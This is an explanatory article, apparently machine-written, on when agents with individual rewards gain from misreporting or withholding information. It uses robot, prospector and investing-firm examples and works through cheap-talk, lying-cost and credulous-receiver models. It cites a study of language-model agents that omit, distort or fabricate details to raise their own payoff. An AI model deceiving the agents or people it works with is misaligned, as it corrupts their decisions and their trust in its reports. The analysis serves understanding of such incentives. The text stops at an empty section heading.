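# When agents with individual rewards gain from misreporting to one another

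## Agents, rewards, observations and messages

Agents that see different parts of a situation can usually act better if they tell one another what they know. Whether they have reason to tell the truth depends on how they earn their rewards. Game theorists have worked on this problem for about four decades. It now also matters in computing, where programs divide up tasks and report to each other. Some learn by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward), and others run on language models.

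In one example, two robots work at a mine with three tunnels. One tunnel holds ten units of ore, another holds two, and the third is flooded. One robot, the scout, has the map. The other, the hauler, knows only that all six possible arrangements are equally likely. Each robot enters one tunnel without seeing where the other goes, and earns what it brings out itself. If both enter the same dry tunnel, they split the ore. If a robot enters the flooded tunnel, it collects nothing and halts all work for the day, and each robot loses three units as a result.

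Before they set off, the scout can radio the hauler. The scout will head for the ten units whatever it reports. If it describes the map truthfully and the hauler believes it, the hauler comes along and each earns five. If the scout swaps the two dry tunnels in its description and the hauler believes it, the hauler goes to the two units and the scout keeps all ten. The scout therefore gains five units by lying. Their interests conflict only partly, though, because the scout doesn't want the hauler to end up in the water.

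These robots have individual rewards, which are calculated separately for each robot, so one can gain while the other loses. If the mine's owner had instead credited both robots with the total haul, they would have a shared reward. The best outcome for both would then be for the scout to go to the ten units and the hauler to the two, for a total of twelve, and the scout could simply tell the hauler that.

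### The game without messages

The standard model for such situations is the partially observable stochastic game. As Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, defines it, it has these parts:

- a set of agents;
- a set *S* of states of the world, and a probability distribution *b*₀ for the first state;
- for each agent *i*, an action set *A*ᵢ;
- for each agent, a set *O*ᵢ of possible observations, with a rule *Z* that gives the probability of every combination of observations once the agents have acted and a new state has come about;
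- a rule *T* that gives the probability of the next state, given the present one and what all the agents do;
- for each agent, a reward function *R*ᵢ;
- a discount factor *γ*, which sets how much later rewards count.

The mine has six states, one per arrangement of the tunnels. The scout observes the state and the hauler observes nothing, an extreme case of partial observability. Each action set contains the three tunnels. Play lasts one step, so *T* and *γ* are not needed. In longer games, an agent's policy maps its own history of observations and actions to a choice of action, which makes the problem much harder than it is for one agent. A single agent can summarize its history as a belief about the state. With two agents, such a belief is not enough, as Garrido-Merchán explains, because each agent must also predict the other's actions, which depend on a history it has never seen.

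The definition does not restrict how the agents' reward functions relate to each other. They may be equal, directly opposed, or anything in between. This last possibility is the general-sum case, which is the one that matters here. When all the reward functions are equal, the game is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, notes that this special case can capture only cooperative behaviour. A Dec-POMDP has a best joint policy, and the task is to find it. With individual rewards, generally no joint policy is best for every agent, so the task is instead to find equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own.

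Even agents that share a reward can gain a lot from communicating. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of two rescuers and a victim behind one of two doors. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is right with probability 0.8. Both score 10 if they enter the victim's door together, −10 if they enter the empty one together, and −20 if they split up. Without communication, the best they can do is ignore their signals and always take the same door, for an average of 0. If both followed their signals, they would split up 32% of the time and average −0.4. If they told each other their signals and had an agreed door for ties, they could average 6.0, the same as a planner who saw both signals. Neither has any reason to misreport its signal, because they share the reward.

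### What agents may not know about each other

In the mine, the hauler does not know something the scout has seen. It might also not know whether the scout is rewarded for its own haul or for the total. In that case the scout has a private reward, and the hauler cannot tell which messages to believe. The hauler might also not know what the scout can do, such as whether it can cross water, and so may make a plan that seems sensible but requires an action the scout cannot take. A robot can be fully informed about one of these things and know nothing about the others.

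Not knowing what another agent wants or can do is a more fundamental kind of ignorance than not having seen a map. In a game theory textbook, Bonanno (2015) distinguishes imperfect information, where players do not know which moves others have already made, from incomplete information, where players do not know which game they are playing. His example is a man who claims that you owe him money and threatens to sue. If you refuse to pay, a tough claimant will go to court, while a soft one will drop the matter because a lawsuit costs him money too. You need to know which type he is to work out your best reply.

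In 1967 and 1968 the economist John Harsanyi proposed a way to bring such cases back within ordinary game theory. Put a chance move at the start. Chance draws a type for every agent from a known probability distribution, and each agent learns its own type and nobody else's. A type is everything an agent knows privately that matters to the game: its reward, its observations, its action set. Ignorance about the game has now become ignorance about a variable with known odds. You no longer face an unknown game against the claimant. You face a known game in which chance has made him tough with, say, probability 0.4, and you did not see the draw. (Harsanyi fitted unknown actions into the same scheme by turning them into payoffs.)

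A strategy in the enlarged game specifies what an agent does for each type it could be, such as tough or soft. A Bayesian equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which every type of every agent gets the highest average reward it can, given the probabilities of the other agents' types and the strategies those agents follow.

Garrido-Merchán works through a small case that also shows why an agent might want to hide its type. A firm decides whether to enter a market, and the incumbent decides whether to fight or tolerate it. The entrant is strong with probability 0.6. The incumbent earns −1 from fighting a strong entrant, 2 from fighting a weak one, and 1 from tolerating either. A weak entrant earns 2 if the incumbent tolerates it, −2 if the incumbent fights, and 0 if it stays out. When both types enter, fighting earns the incumbent 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 on average, less than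 1, so it tolerates the entrant and a weak firm earns 2. If the incumbent had known the firm was weak, it would have fought, so the weak firm would have stayed out and earned 0. The weak firm loses this advantage when the probability of a strong entrant is below one third, because the incumbent then fights.

Harsanyi's device relies on the strong assumption that all agents start from the same prior probabilities. For agents that learn by training, the closest equivalent to this prior is the mixture of partners they met in training. Garrido-Merchán points out that changing that mixture changes the learned policy even if every individual partner stays the same.

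### Adding messages

Agents can talk in a stage between learning their types and acting. Each agent sends a message from a fixed set, all the agents see the messages, and then they act. In the simplest version, which economists call cheap talk, messages do not directly affect anyone's reward or commit anyone to anything, and receivers cannot verify them. A message then affects its sender only through what the receivers do next. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025) uses the same set-up for two learning agents, one that sends information and one that acts on it. The sender's objective can be the same as the actor's or totally different.

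The table gives the robots' average rewards for several ways of using the radio. In every row the scout itself goes to the ten units.

| The scout's message | The hauler's response | Scout | Hauler | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole map, truthfully | Believes it and joins the scout | 5 | 5 | No: the scout gains by swapping the dry tunnels |
| The map with the dry tunnels swapped | Believes it and takes the two units | 10 | 2 | No: a hauler that expects the swap reverses it and earns 5 |
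| Only which tunnel is under water | Picks a dry tunnel at random | 7.5 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Only which tunnel holds two units | Goes there | 10 | 2 | Yes |
| Noise | Ignores it and picks any tunnel | 4 | 1.33 | Yes |

The first row would be full revelation, an equilibrium in which every type reports itself truthfully and the receiver believes the report. The mine has no such equilibrium. The scout can credibly pass on only information about the water, where the two robots' interests coincide. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) states the general rule that cheap talk can inform when interests are sufficiently aligned. The standard model of a biased sender determines exactly how much cheap talk can convey as the sender's and receiver's preferred actions move apart.

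The last row is a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Every cheap-talk game has one, however closely the agents' interests align. Suppose the hauler ignores the radio. The scout then earns the same whatever it transmits, so it may as well transmit noise. If it does, the hauler has no reason to listen. Neither agent can earn more by changing only its own behavior. By the same reasoning, every equilibrium of the game without messages remains an equilibrium when messages are added. Garrido-Merchán concludes, for people who train agents, that a run that ends with an unused channel has not failed to converge, and that a larger channel will not fix the problem.

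In the mine, babbling gives the scout an average of 4 and the hauler 1.33, whereas a truthful report that the hauler believed would have given each of them 5. The scout is tempted to misreport only about the two dry tunnels, but if the hauler responds by switching off the radio, it also loses the warning about the water.

### False messages and false beliefs

A misreport is a message that states something other than what the sender privately knows, so a false message need not be a misreport. If the scout faithfully passes on an out-of-date map, the hauler may end up in the water through an honest mistake. A misreport can also be true by accident, as when the scout swaps the tunnels in its message but its map already had them the wrong way round. An observer who sees only the message and the mine cannot always tell whether the scout misreported.

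Withholding means leaving out relevant private information without stating anything false. In the fourth row of the table, the scout truthfully says which tunnel holds two units but says nothing about the others. The hauler knows that one of those holds ten units, of which it would get five, and that it would lose three in the other. Choosing between them at random would gain it an average of (5 − 3) / 2 = 1, so it chooses the tunnel with two units. The scout gains as much as it would have from a successful lie, although the hauler believes nothing false.

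*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of groups of language-model agents in simulated workflows, treats withholding and misreporting as one risk. An agent with privileged information omits, distorts or fabricates details to raise its own payoff, the agents downstream act on its report, and the coordination looks successful. Grouping the two is reasonable for describing the damage, but preventing it requires treating them separately, because a penalty for false statements does not deter withholding.

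Sending a false message is also different from creating a false belief. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) models a sender who wants the receiver to think highly of something. It defines lying as the distance between the message sent and the message that the shared language prescribes, and deception as the distance between the resulting belief and what the sender itself expects to be true. A sender who always adds two to the true figure lies every time but deceives nobody who knows the habit, since the receiver subtracts two. If a sender reports the true figure to the same receiver, the sender tells no lie, but the receiver still subtracts two and ends up with an estimate that is two units too low.

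In a similar case in the mine, the scout always sends a complete map. It marks the water correctly but tosses a coin to decide which dry tunnel to call the rich one, so half its messages are false. A hauler that knows about the coin learns only where the water is and picks a dry tunnel at random. The scout's reward is 7.5 and the hauler's is 3.5, the same as when the scout reported only the water. The hauler isn't deceived, but it earns less than the five units it would get if it knew the whole map, because it can't learn from the messages which dry tunnel is rich.

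A sender has an incentive to misreport whenever it would gain from a false message that the receiver believed. The deception succeeds only if the receiver does believe it, and a receiver that foresees the incentive will discount the message. Between agents that understand each other's rewards, the usual harm is therefore lost information, which can hurt the sender too. To be deceived, a receiver has to be wrong about the sender's incentives. For example, a hauler whose previous partners all worked for a shared reward has had no reason to doubt a map, so it will believe the swapped one and drive to the two units.

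## How a difference in rewards becomes a false message

A hauler whose partners have all worked for a shared reward is right to believe their maps, because none of them could gain by departing from a joint policy with the highest expected reward. A joint policy covers what each agent reports as well as what it does. If one agent departs from the policy while the others keep to it, the result is another joint policy, whose expected reward cannot be higher, and every agent receives that same reward.

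Truthful messages are part of such a best policy. If every agent reports all it has observed, each can do what a planner with all the observations would tell it to, and no joint policy does better than that planner. In the mine, if the owner credited both robots with the total haul, a truthful map would lead to the largest possible total, so a false one could not increase it. The argument also holds for some unequal rewards, because the agents only need to rank joint policies in the same order. If the owner credited the scout with 60% of the total haul and the hauler with 40%, the scout would still gain nothing from a false map.

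This shows that truthful communication is an equilibrium, but the agents may settle on a worse one. In a minimal example from Garrido-Merchán, a sender sees whether the world is in state A or state B, each with probability one half, and both agents earn 1 if the receiver picks the matching action and 0 otherwise. Without messages they average 0.5. With two symbols they can earn 1 every time, but two codes do this equally well, and babbling is also an equilibrium. Pairs of agents that trained separately may have adopted opposite codes. If a sender from one pair then works with a receiver from the other, the receiver picks the wrong action every time and both earn 0, less than they would by guessing. An observer might conclude that the sender was lying, although it was using its own code correctly.

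A false message does not prove that rewards conflict, because a sender may also have good reason to misreport to a partner with the same goal if that partner misreads the truth. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) models receivers who discount messages by a rule of thumb instead of working out what the sender is doing. The sender in that model is biased, but an unbiased one would also exaggerate to such a receiver. If the receiver subtracts two from every report, as the one described earlier does, both agents are better off when the sender adds two. This is consistent with the argument above, because a truthful sender and a receiver that discounts the truth are not following a best joint policy.

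### When a misreport pays

Let *t* be what the sender privately knows and *m* a false message. Write *a*(*m*) for the receiver's action after the false message and *a*(*t*) for its action after a truthful one. The sender's reward from an action is *U*(*a*, *t*), and *c*(*m*, *t*) is the penalty or other cost it expects from sending the false message. The misreport pays if

E[*U*(*a*(*m*), *t*)] − *c*(*m*, *t*) > E[*U*(*a*(*t*), *t*)].

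The expectations average over whatever the sender is unsure of, such as how the receiver will respond. In the original mine, where each robot keeps its own haul, the left side is 10 for a swapped map and the right side is 5.

The inequality can hold only if the sender knows something that the receiver doesn't. If the hauler had its own copy of the map, it would use that, and the scout's report would change nothing. The message must also change the receiver's action. It doesn't in a babbling equilibrium, or when the receiver has only one possible action, as when the hauler fits into just one of the tunnels.

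The two agents must also rank the receiver's actions differently. If the receiver answers the truth with the action that is best for itself, and that action is also best for the sender, no other message can bring the sender more. The receiver that subtracts two is an exception, because it answers the truth with an action that is bad for both. The agents can still agree about some things, as the scout and the hauler do about the water. Disagreement is not enough by itself, because some message must also be able to produce the action the sender prefers. A scout might most prefer that the hauler stay at the depot, but if no map would make it stay, that preference gives the scout no reason to lie.

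Finally, the expected penalty must be smaller than the gain. The scout gains five units from a swapped map. If the owner inspects the tunnels one day in four and fines the scout 20 units for a false report, the expected fine is also five units, which cancels the gain.

The inequality takes the receiver's responses as given. But a receiver that understands the sender's rewards will change its responses, and this changes which messages are worth sending. Working out how much information the messages carry therefore requires solving for both agents' strategies at once.

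### A sender that wants slightly more

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, solved this problem for a sender that only talks and a receiver that only acts. (In the mine the sender also acts, which the next section covers.) In an example that fits their model, a prospecting robot has surveyed a site and knows what share *t* of a fleet of trucks the site needs. A dispatcher knows only that all values of *t* between 0 and 1 are equally likely. It hears the prospector's report and decides what share *y* to send. The dispatcher loses (*y* − *t*)², so it wants to send exactly what the site needs. The prospector's individual reward depends on how fast its own site is worked. It loses (*y* − *t* − *b*)², so it wants the dispatcher to send *b* more than the site needs. Both agents know *b*, which is called the bias.

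If the dispatcher believed every report, the prospector would report *t* + *b*, or 1 if that sum exceeded 1. Compared with truthful reporting, this would reduce the prospector's loss from *b*² to zero and raise the dispatcher's from zero to *b*², except at sites near the top of the scale. A dispatcher that foresees this will subtract *b* from every report, so the prospector will add 2*b*, and so on until the reports pile up at 1.

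Changing the language the agents use does not prevent this. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which each state had its own message, so the dispatcher could always work out *t* and send exactly that share. A prospector at a site that needs *t* would then send the message for *t* + *b*, because that would get it the share it wants. Full revelation is therefore not an equilibrium for any bias above zero.

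Coarser messages can still be used in equilibrium. In any equilibrium, the dispatcher responds to each message with a share, and the prospector picks the message that produces the share closest to *t* + *b*. As *t* rises, that share rises or stays the same, so the states that lead to any one share form an interval. A dispatcher that knows only that the state lies in a certain interval sends the midpoint, because this minimises its expected squared loss.

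The boundaries of the intervals follow from this. At the boundary *t*ᵢ between two neighbouring intervals, the prospector must be indifferent between their messages. Otherwise prospectors just to one side of the boundary would switch. Its preferred share, *t*ᵢ + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

*t*ᵢ + *b* = ½ [(*t*ᵢ₋₁ + *t*ᵢ)/2 + (*t*ᵢ + *t*ᵢ₊₁)/2].

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

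*t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*ᵢ = (*t*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ₋₁) + 4*b*.

Each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. Low reports are more precise because the prospector has no incentive to understate its site's need, so the dispatcher has less reason to doubt them.

If the lowest interval has length *w* and there are *N* intervals, their lengths are *w*, *w* + 4*b*, *w* + 8*b* and so on. They must add up to 1, so

*Nw* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1) = 1.

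Since *w* has to be positive, *N* intervals are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1.

With a bias of 1/20, three intervals are possible, because 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 0.6, but four are not, because 0.1 × 4 × 3 = 1.2. The lowest of the three has length (1 − 0.6)/3 = 2/15, and the next two have lengths 5/15 and 8/15, so the cuts fall at 2/15 and 7/15. The dispatcher sends 1/15, 3/10 or 11/15 of the fleet, depending on the message. An interval of length *L* contributes *L*³/12 to the dispatcher's expected loss, which totals about 0.016. With no message, the dispatcher would always send half the fleet, and its expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083.

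There are two other equilibria at this bias. In one, the prospector reports only whether the site needs more or less than 0.4 of the fleet, and the dispatcher's expected loss is about 0.023. The other is babbling. Both agents do best on average in the equilibrium with three intervals. The prospector's expected loss is always the dispatcher's plus *b*², because the dispatcher's responses are right on average and so fall short of what the prospector wants by an average of *b*. With three intervals, the prospector's expected loss is about 0.018. If it could bind itself to tell the truth, it would lose only *b*² = 0.0025. Although its reports deceive nobody, the prospector's temptation to exaggerate therefore raises each agent's expected loss by about 0.016.

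The table shows how fast the information disappears as the bias grows. The last column gives the dispatcher's loss if it stopped asking for reports and let the prospector choose the share.

| Bias *b* | Most intervals possible | Dispatcher's expected loss with that many | Dispatcher's loss if the prospector decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.0100 |
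| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.0400 |
| 0.25 | 1 (babbling) | 0.083 | 0.0625 |
| 0.30 | 1 (babbling) | 0.083 | 0.0900 |

When the bias is 1/4 or more, only babbling is possible, even though the two agents still agree about a good deal. At *b* = 1/4, both would rather see a site that needs 0.9 of the fleet get 0.9 than get half. The last column is based on a result by the economist Wouter Dessein, which Kartik (2008) recounts in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. Whenever cheap talk can convey anything in this model, the dispatcher does even better by handing over the decision. It then bears the full bias, but this hurts it less than losing information by insisting on reports.

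The number of intervals depends only on the bias, as long as there are enough messages to name them all. Garrido-Merchán therefore argues that how much agents with partly conflicting rewards communicate is really a measure of how far their rewards diverge. This applies to agents that have reached an equilibrium, and experiments would have to test whether agents that learn by trial and error reach one.

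Intervals also arise without squared losses. Sobel and Crawford derived them under much more general assumptions about what the two sides want, as long as the private information is a single number. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and gave a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

In these equilibria, the prospector can truthfully report which of the three intervals the state lies in and withhold the rest, so it need not lie. It could also send three false statements or three meaningless symbols in the same equilibrium, because the dispatcher interprets each message only by the states in which the prospector sends it. The conflict of interest determines how much information the prospector conveys, but not whether its messages are literally true. To explain why biased senders exaggerate, the model needs something that ties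 messages to their literal meaning.

It also matters that both agents know the bias. If the prospector's reward is private, the dispatcher may not know whether the prospector is biased. Kartik and colleagues describe a model of this kind by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken. When the possible bias is small, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals low states exactly but reports only an interval for high ones. An unbiased prospector can credibly report a low state because a biased one would not want to admit to it. After a high report, the dispatcher has to allow for both possibilities. Biased prospectors tend to send higher reports than unbiased ones, and the dispatcher's response is right only on average across the two kinds. On average, it therefore sends too many trucks to biased prospectors and too few to unbiased ones, which lose trucks because others might be lying.

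### When lying has a cost

Suppose now that lying lowers the prospector's reward. Kartik lists several reasons why it might: audits may uncover a false report and bring a penalty, falsifying data takes effort, and people in experiments show some aversion to lying itself. In his main example, the sender loses an additional *k*(*m* − *t*)² when it reports *m* and the truth is *t*. A report twice as far from the truth brings four times the loss, and a larger *k* increases the loss from any false report.

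An equilibrium in which each state has its own message is now conceivable. Let *ρ*(*t*) be the report that the prospector sends in state *t*, and suppose the dispatcher knows this rule and works back from the report to the state. If the prospector raises its report a little, the dispatcher infers a slightly higher state and sends slightly more trucks. Since it was sending *b* too few for the prospector's taste, this is worth 2*b* to the prospector per unit of extra share, and one unit of extra report produces 1/*ρ*′(*t*) units of extra share. The same unit of report adds 2*k*(*ρ*(*t*) − *t*) to the cost of lying. The prospector stops exaggerating when the two are equal:

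*k*(*ρ*(*t*) − *t*) *ρ*′(*t*) = *b*.

A truthful report would make the left side zero, so the prospector must exaggerate. The exaggeration is zero for the lowest state and soon levels off near *b*/*k* as the state rises. With *b* = 0.05 and *k* = 0.5, it is about 0.1 over most of the scale.

If the scale has no upper limit, this can go on indefinitely, and Kartik and colleagues prove that the receiver then learns every state exactly, however small the penalty for lying. On a scale from 0 to 1, the prospector runs out of higher reports to send, and Kartik shows that the receiver then cannot learn every state exactly, even if the penalty is very large. In the equilibria he studies, senders with low states reveal them through exaggerated reports, while senders with high states all claim the maximum.

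For *b* = 0.05 and *k* = 0.5, Kartik's equations give a dividing line of about 0.88. Prospectors at sites that need more than this all report that they need the whole fleet, and the dispatcher sends each of them about 0.94 of it. At every other site, the dispatcher subtracts the exaggeration and sends exactly the right number of trucks. Its expected loss is about 0.00015, roughly a hundredth of what it was when lying carried no penalty. The dispatcher learns far more from these reports, although almost all are false, than it did from three truthful intervals.

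The prospector is penalized for exaggerating even though the dispatcher isn't fooled. It exaggerates anyway because the dispatcher would subtract 0.1 from a truthful report too and send too few trucks. The prospector is still better off than when lying carried no penalty. Its expected loss, including the penalty, is about 0.007, compared with 0.018 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. An agent in its position would therefore welcome a rule that punished its own false reports. A harsher penalty (a larger *k*) would also reduce the penalty it actually incurs, because it would exaggerate less. On most of the scale, the penalty incurred is close to *b*²/*k*.

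Even a modest penalty for lying can make reports informative when cheap talk would convey nothing. In Kartik's example, all equilibria of the kind he studies carry some information if the bias is below *k* + 1/4, where *k* scales the penalty, whereas cheap talk requires a bias below 1/4. As *k* approaches zero, nearly all senders claim the maximum, and what the receiver can learn approaches what cheap talk would reveal, which is only the interval containing the true value. The penalty can also make the receiver better off listening to reports and deciding for itself than handing the decision to the sender. This holds when *k* is at least 1/4 and the bias is below 3/16.

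Kartik extends the model to cover withholding, which a penalty for false statements does not deter, by letting the sender stay silent or make vague statements at no cost. He considers a sender so biased that it always wants the receiver to believe the state is the highest possible. In one equilibrium, the receiver treats silence as a sign of the lowest state, so no sender gains by staying silent, and the exaggerated reports continue as before. This requires the receiver to know that the sender has the information and which way it is biased. A dispatcher that thought the prospector might not have finished its survey would have no reason to treat silence as a sign of the lowest state.

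### When some receivers believe what they hear

Credulous receivers also give messages a literal meaning that matters to the sender. Suppose the dispatcher takes reports at face value with probability *q*, and otherwise understands what the prospector is doing. The prospector can't tell which kind of dispatcher it faces. Kartik and colleagues solve this case for a scale without limits. If the prospector raises its report by one unit, the dispatcher that sees through it sends one unit more, which is worth 2(1 − *q*)*b* to the prospector in expectation. The credulous dispatcher also sends one unit more. Once the report is above *t* + *b*, this dispatcher is already sending more than even the prospector wants, so the extra unit costs the prospector 2*q*(*m* − *t* − *b*). The two effects balance when

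*m* = *t* + *b*/*q*.

If every dispatcher is credulous, the prospector exaggerates by exactly *b* and gets what it wants. If only one in ten is credulous, it exaggerates by ten times as much. With a bias of 0.05, the report is then 0.5 above the truth. A dispatcher that sees through the exaggeration subtracts 0.5 and sends the right number of trucks, while a credulous one sends half a fleet too many. That is also more than the prospector wanted, which was only 0.05 extra. The rarer credulous dispatchers are, the larger the error each of them makes, because the prospector exaggerates more when it expects more dispatchers to discount its reports. The prospector will exaggerate even if no dispatcher is credulous, as long as it believes some might be.

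Here the sender deceives the receiver in Kartik and colleagues' sense, because it creates false beliefs through its messages and exploits them. In the cheap-talk model, by contrast, the receiver's beliefs may be vague, but they are right on average.

The consequences change when one sender addresses many receivers and cares only about their average response. Suppose the prospector broadcasts a single report to a hundred truck operators, ten of them credulous. It again exaggerates by *b*/*q*, which here is 10*b*. The credulous operators overshoot by that amount and the others respond correctly, so the average overshoots by *b*. The prospector gets the outcome it wants in every state, and the whole loss falls on the credulous operators. The sender can therefore benefit from its bias, whereas if all receivers saw through its messages, the bias would only destroy information and the sender would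 prefer not to have it. Kartik and colleagues use this contrast to explain why financial firms might not separate their analysts from their investment bankers unless regulators made them. As long as some investors believe the analysts, a firm can profit from the conflict of interest.

When the scale has an upper limit, the sender cannot exaggerate high states by the full amount, as was also true with lying costs. The two cases are almost the same mathematically. Kartik shows that a receiver who is credulous with probability *q* affects the sender like a cost of lying with *k* = *q*/(1 − *q*), except that the least costly message is then the one that steers the credulous receiver to the sender's preferred action. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) constructs an equilibrium for the bounded case in which the sender reveals low states by adding *b*/*q* and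 reports high states only by interval. With a bias *b* of 0.05 and one receiver in five credulous, the exaggeration is 0.25, so on a scale from 0 to 1 no state above 0.75 can have its own message.

These predictions resemble what people do in laboratory versions of the game. Ottaviani and Squintani point to experiments by Dickhaut and colleagues (1995) and by Cai and Wang (2006), in which senders exaggerated, receivers learned more than the cheap-talk model allows, and the highest messages carried the least information. The agreement is only rough, since the experiments used a handful of discrete states. An aversion to lying would also produce much the same pattern as credulous receivers.

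In this equilibrium, warning credulous receivers to protect them means that the receivers who were never credulous learn less. As the share of credulous receivers falls, the sender exaggerates more, so its reports reach the top of the scale sooner and it reveals a smaller range of states exactly. Reducing the sender's bias has the opposite effect, because a less biased sender exaggerates less and reveals more states.

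## Misreporting one's own rewards before coordinating

In the truck example, only the dispatcher acted on the report, which was about a site. Often both agents act after talking, and each needs to predict what the other will do. The other's action depends on its reward, which may be private. An agent that reports its own reward is therefore telling its partner what to expect, and the agent may gain if its partner expects the wrong thing.

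### When to believe a promise

Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, study two firms that each decide whether to invest, for example in new software. Investing costs a firm 90 and returns 100 only if the other firm also invests, so each gains 10 if both invest, and a firm that invests alone loses 90. Each firm also receives an amount *x* whenever the other invests, whether or not it invests itself. This spillover can be positive, as when one firm's investment creates extra demand in the local economy, or negative, as when a business partner's upgrade causes the firm extra costs.

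Suppose both firms know all these numbers. Then both investing is an equilibrium, and so is neither investing. Both firms prefer the first as long as *x* is above −10. Now suppose firm 1 tells firm 2 that it will invest. The economist Joseph Farrell argued that firm 2 can believe this, because if firm 1 expects firm 2 to believe it and invest, investing is also best for firm 1. Such a statement is self-committing, meaning that the speaker would want to carry it out if the listener believed it.

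The game theorist Robert Aumann objected that this isn't enough. Suppose *x* is 1. Firm 1 then gains a unit if firm 2 invests, even if firm 1 doesn't, so it would make the same promise whatever it planned to do. If *q* is the probability that firm 2 believes the promise and invests, investing earns firm 1 an average of 100*q* − 90 more than holding back. If firm 1 is less than 90% sure that firm 2 will believe it and invest, it therefore holds back, but it still makes the promise because doing so may bring it the extra unit.

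Aumann's objection suggests a stricter test. A statement is self-signalling if only a speaker who was telling the truth would want the listener to believe it. When *x* is −1, "I will invest" is self-signalling, because a firm that planned to hold back would lose a unit if the other firm invested.

The same test applies to statements about oneself. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company with a demanding job and an undemanding one, where Sally knows whether she is able enough for the demanding job. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she wants the company to think she has high ability only when she does, so the company can believe her. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the company learns nothing from her claim.

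Experiments with known rewards have not settled the dispute over promises. *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) tested Aumann's conjecture in the laboratory, and Baliga and Morris count it as evidence for Farrell's side. Another experimental study, *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, supports Aumann. Talking moved its players towards the better equilibrium, but their agreements were fragile when each player strictly preferred the other to make a particular choice. Equilibrium analysis can't decide the matter either, because investing and not investing are both equilibria here with or without talk, but it can when one firm's reward is private.

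### An investment that pays only if both make it

Suppose now that firm 1's cost is 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and only firm 1 knows which. Firm 2's cost is 90, as both firms know. With a cost of 110, firm 1 never invests, because it would lose at least 10 by doing so. Without messages, firm 2's gain from investing is therefore at most

4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 90 = −10.

Firm 2 does not invest, so a low-cost firm 1 doesn't either. This is true for any *x*, although four times out of five both firms would gain 10 + *x* by investing together.

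Firm 1 reports its cost before the two firms decide. The table shows what firm 1 earns if firm 2 believes the report and firm 1 then does what is best for itself.

| Spillover *x* | Firm 1's true cost | Firm 1 earns if it reports 90 | Firm 1 earns if it reports 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 90 | 9 | 0 |
| −1 | 110 | −1 | 0 |
| +1 | 90 | 11 | 0 |
| +1 | 110 | 1 | 0 |

With a spillover of −1, firm 1 does best by reporting its cost truthfully, whether high or low. Full revelation is an equilibrium, and each firm earns 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 on average. With a spillover of +1, a high-cost firm 1 would rather report a low cost, because it gains a unit when firm 2 invests. Firm 1 would then report "90" whatever its cost, and firm 2 would learn nothing from the report.

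The firms can't solve this problem with vaguer messages. Suppose two messages led firm 2 to invest with different probabilities. Firm 1 would always send the one with the higher probability, because it benefits from firm 2's investment regardless of its own cost or action. So all the messages firm 1 sends in equilibrium must lead to the same probability, and firm 2 learns nothing that changes how likely it is to invest. Baliga and Morris prove this for any game in which the listener has only two actions and every type of speaker prefers the same one. The prospector could still convey something to the dispatcher because the dispatcher had many possible responses, and prospectors at different sites wanted different ones.

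Every equilibrium with *x* = +1 therefore has no investment, although joint investment is now worth 11 to each firm instead of 9. Each firm forgoes 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 on average because, one time in five, firm 1 would gain one unit by lying. Only the spillover to the high-cost type matters here. If it were negative for that type and positive for everyone else, truthful reports would still be an equilibrium. An expected penalty of slightly more than one unit for a false report would also make truthful reports an equilibrium.

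Baliga and Morris identify two obstacles to full revelation in games where only one side has a private reward. One is a positive spillover. The other arises when the speaker dislikes the equilibrium that would follow the truth. Suppose a low-cost firm 1 loses 11 when firm 2 invests, while firm 2 still loses only 1 when firm 1 does. If both invest, firm 1 gets 100 − 90 − 11 = −1 and firm 2 gets 9. If firm 1 admits to a low cost and firm 2 responds by investing, firm 1 has to invest too, because it would lose 11 by not investing and only 1 by investing. It therefore prefers to say that its cost is 110, so that neither invests and it earns 0. A firm willing to invest thus pretends to be unwilling, which is the reverse of the lie told under a positive spillover.

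The impossibility result requires that only one firm talks. In another of Baliga and Morris's examples, both firms have private costs and both send messages. Each firm's cost is 10 with probability 1/2, 90 with probability 1/3 and 110 with probability 1/6, and the spillover is +1. In one equilibrium, firms with a cost of 90 send one message and all others send a second. If the messages differ, neither firm invests. If both firms report 90, both invest. If both send the second message, firms with a cost of 10 invest and those with a cost of 110 do not, so each firm expects the other to invest with probability 3/4.

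Reporting 90 gives a firm a one in three chance that the other firm will certainly invest. The other message gives it a two in three chance that the other firm will invest with probability 3/4, or one half overall. A firm with a cost of 110 only wants the highest chance that its partner invests, so it chooses the second message. A firm with a cost of 90 needs to be at least 90% sure of its partner before it invests, so it prefers the first. Without messages, only firms with a cost of 10 invest in the best equilibrium, and they earn 40.5 on average. Messages raise this to 43.8 and raise the earnings of firms with a cost of 90 from 0.5 to 3.7. Firms with a cost of 110 earn 0.5 either way. Every type would like its partner to invest, but the types differ in how much certainty they need, so their messages can convey some information.

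### When each agent prefers a different outcome

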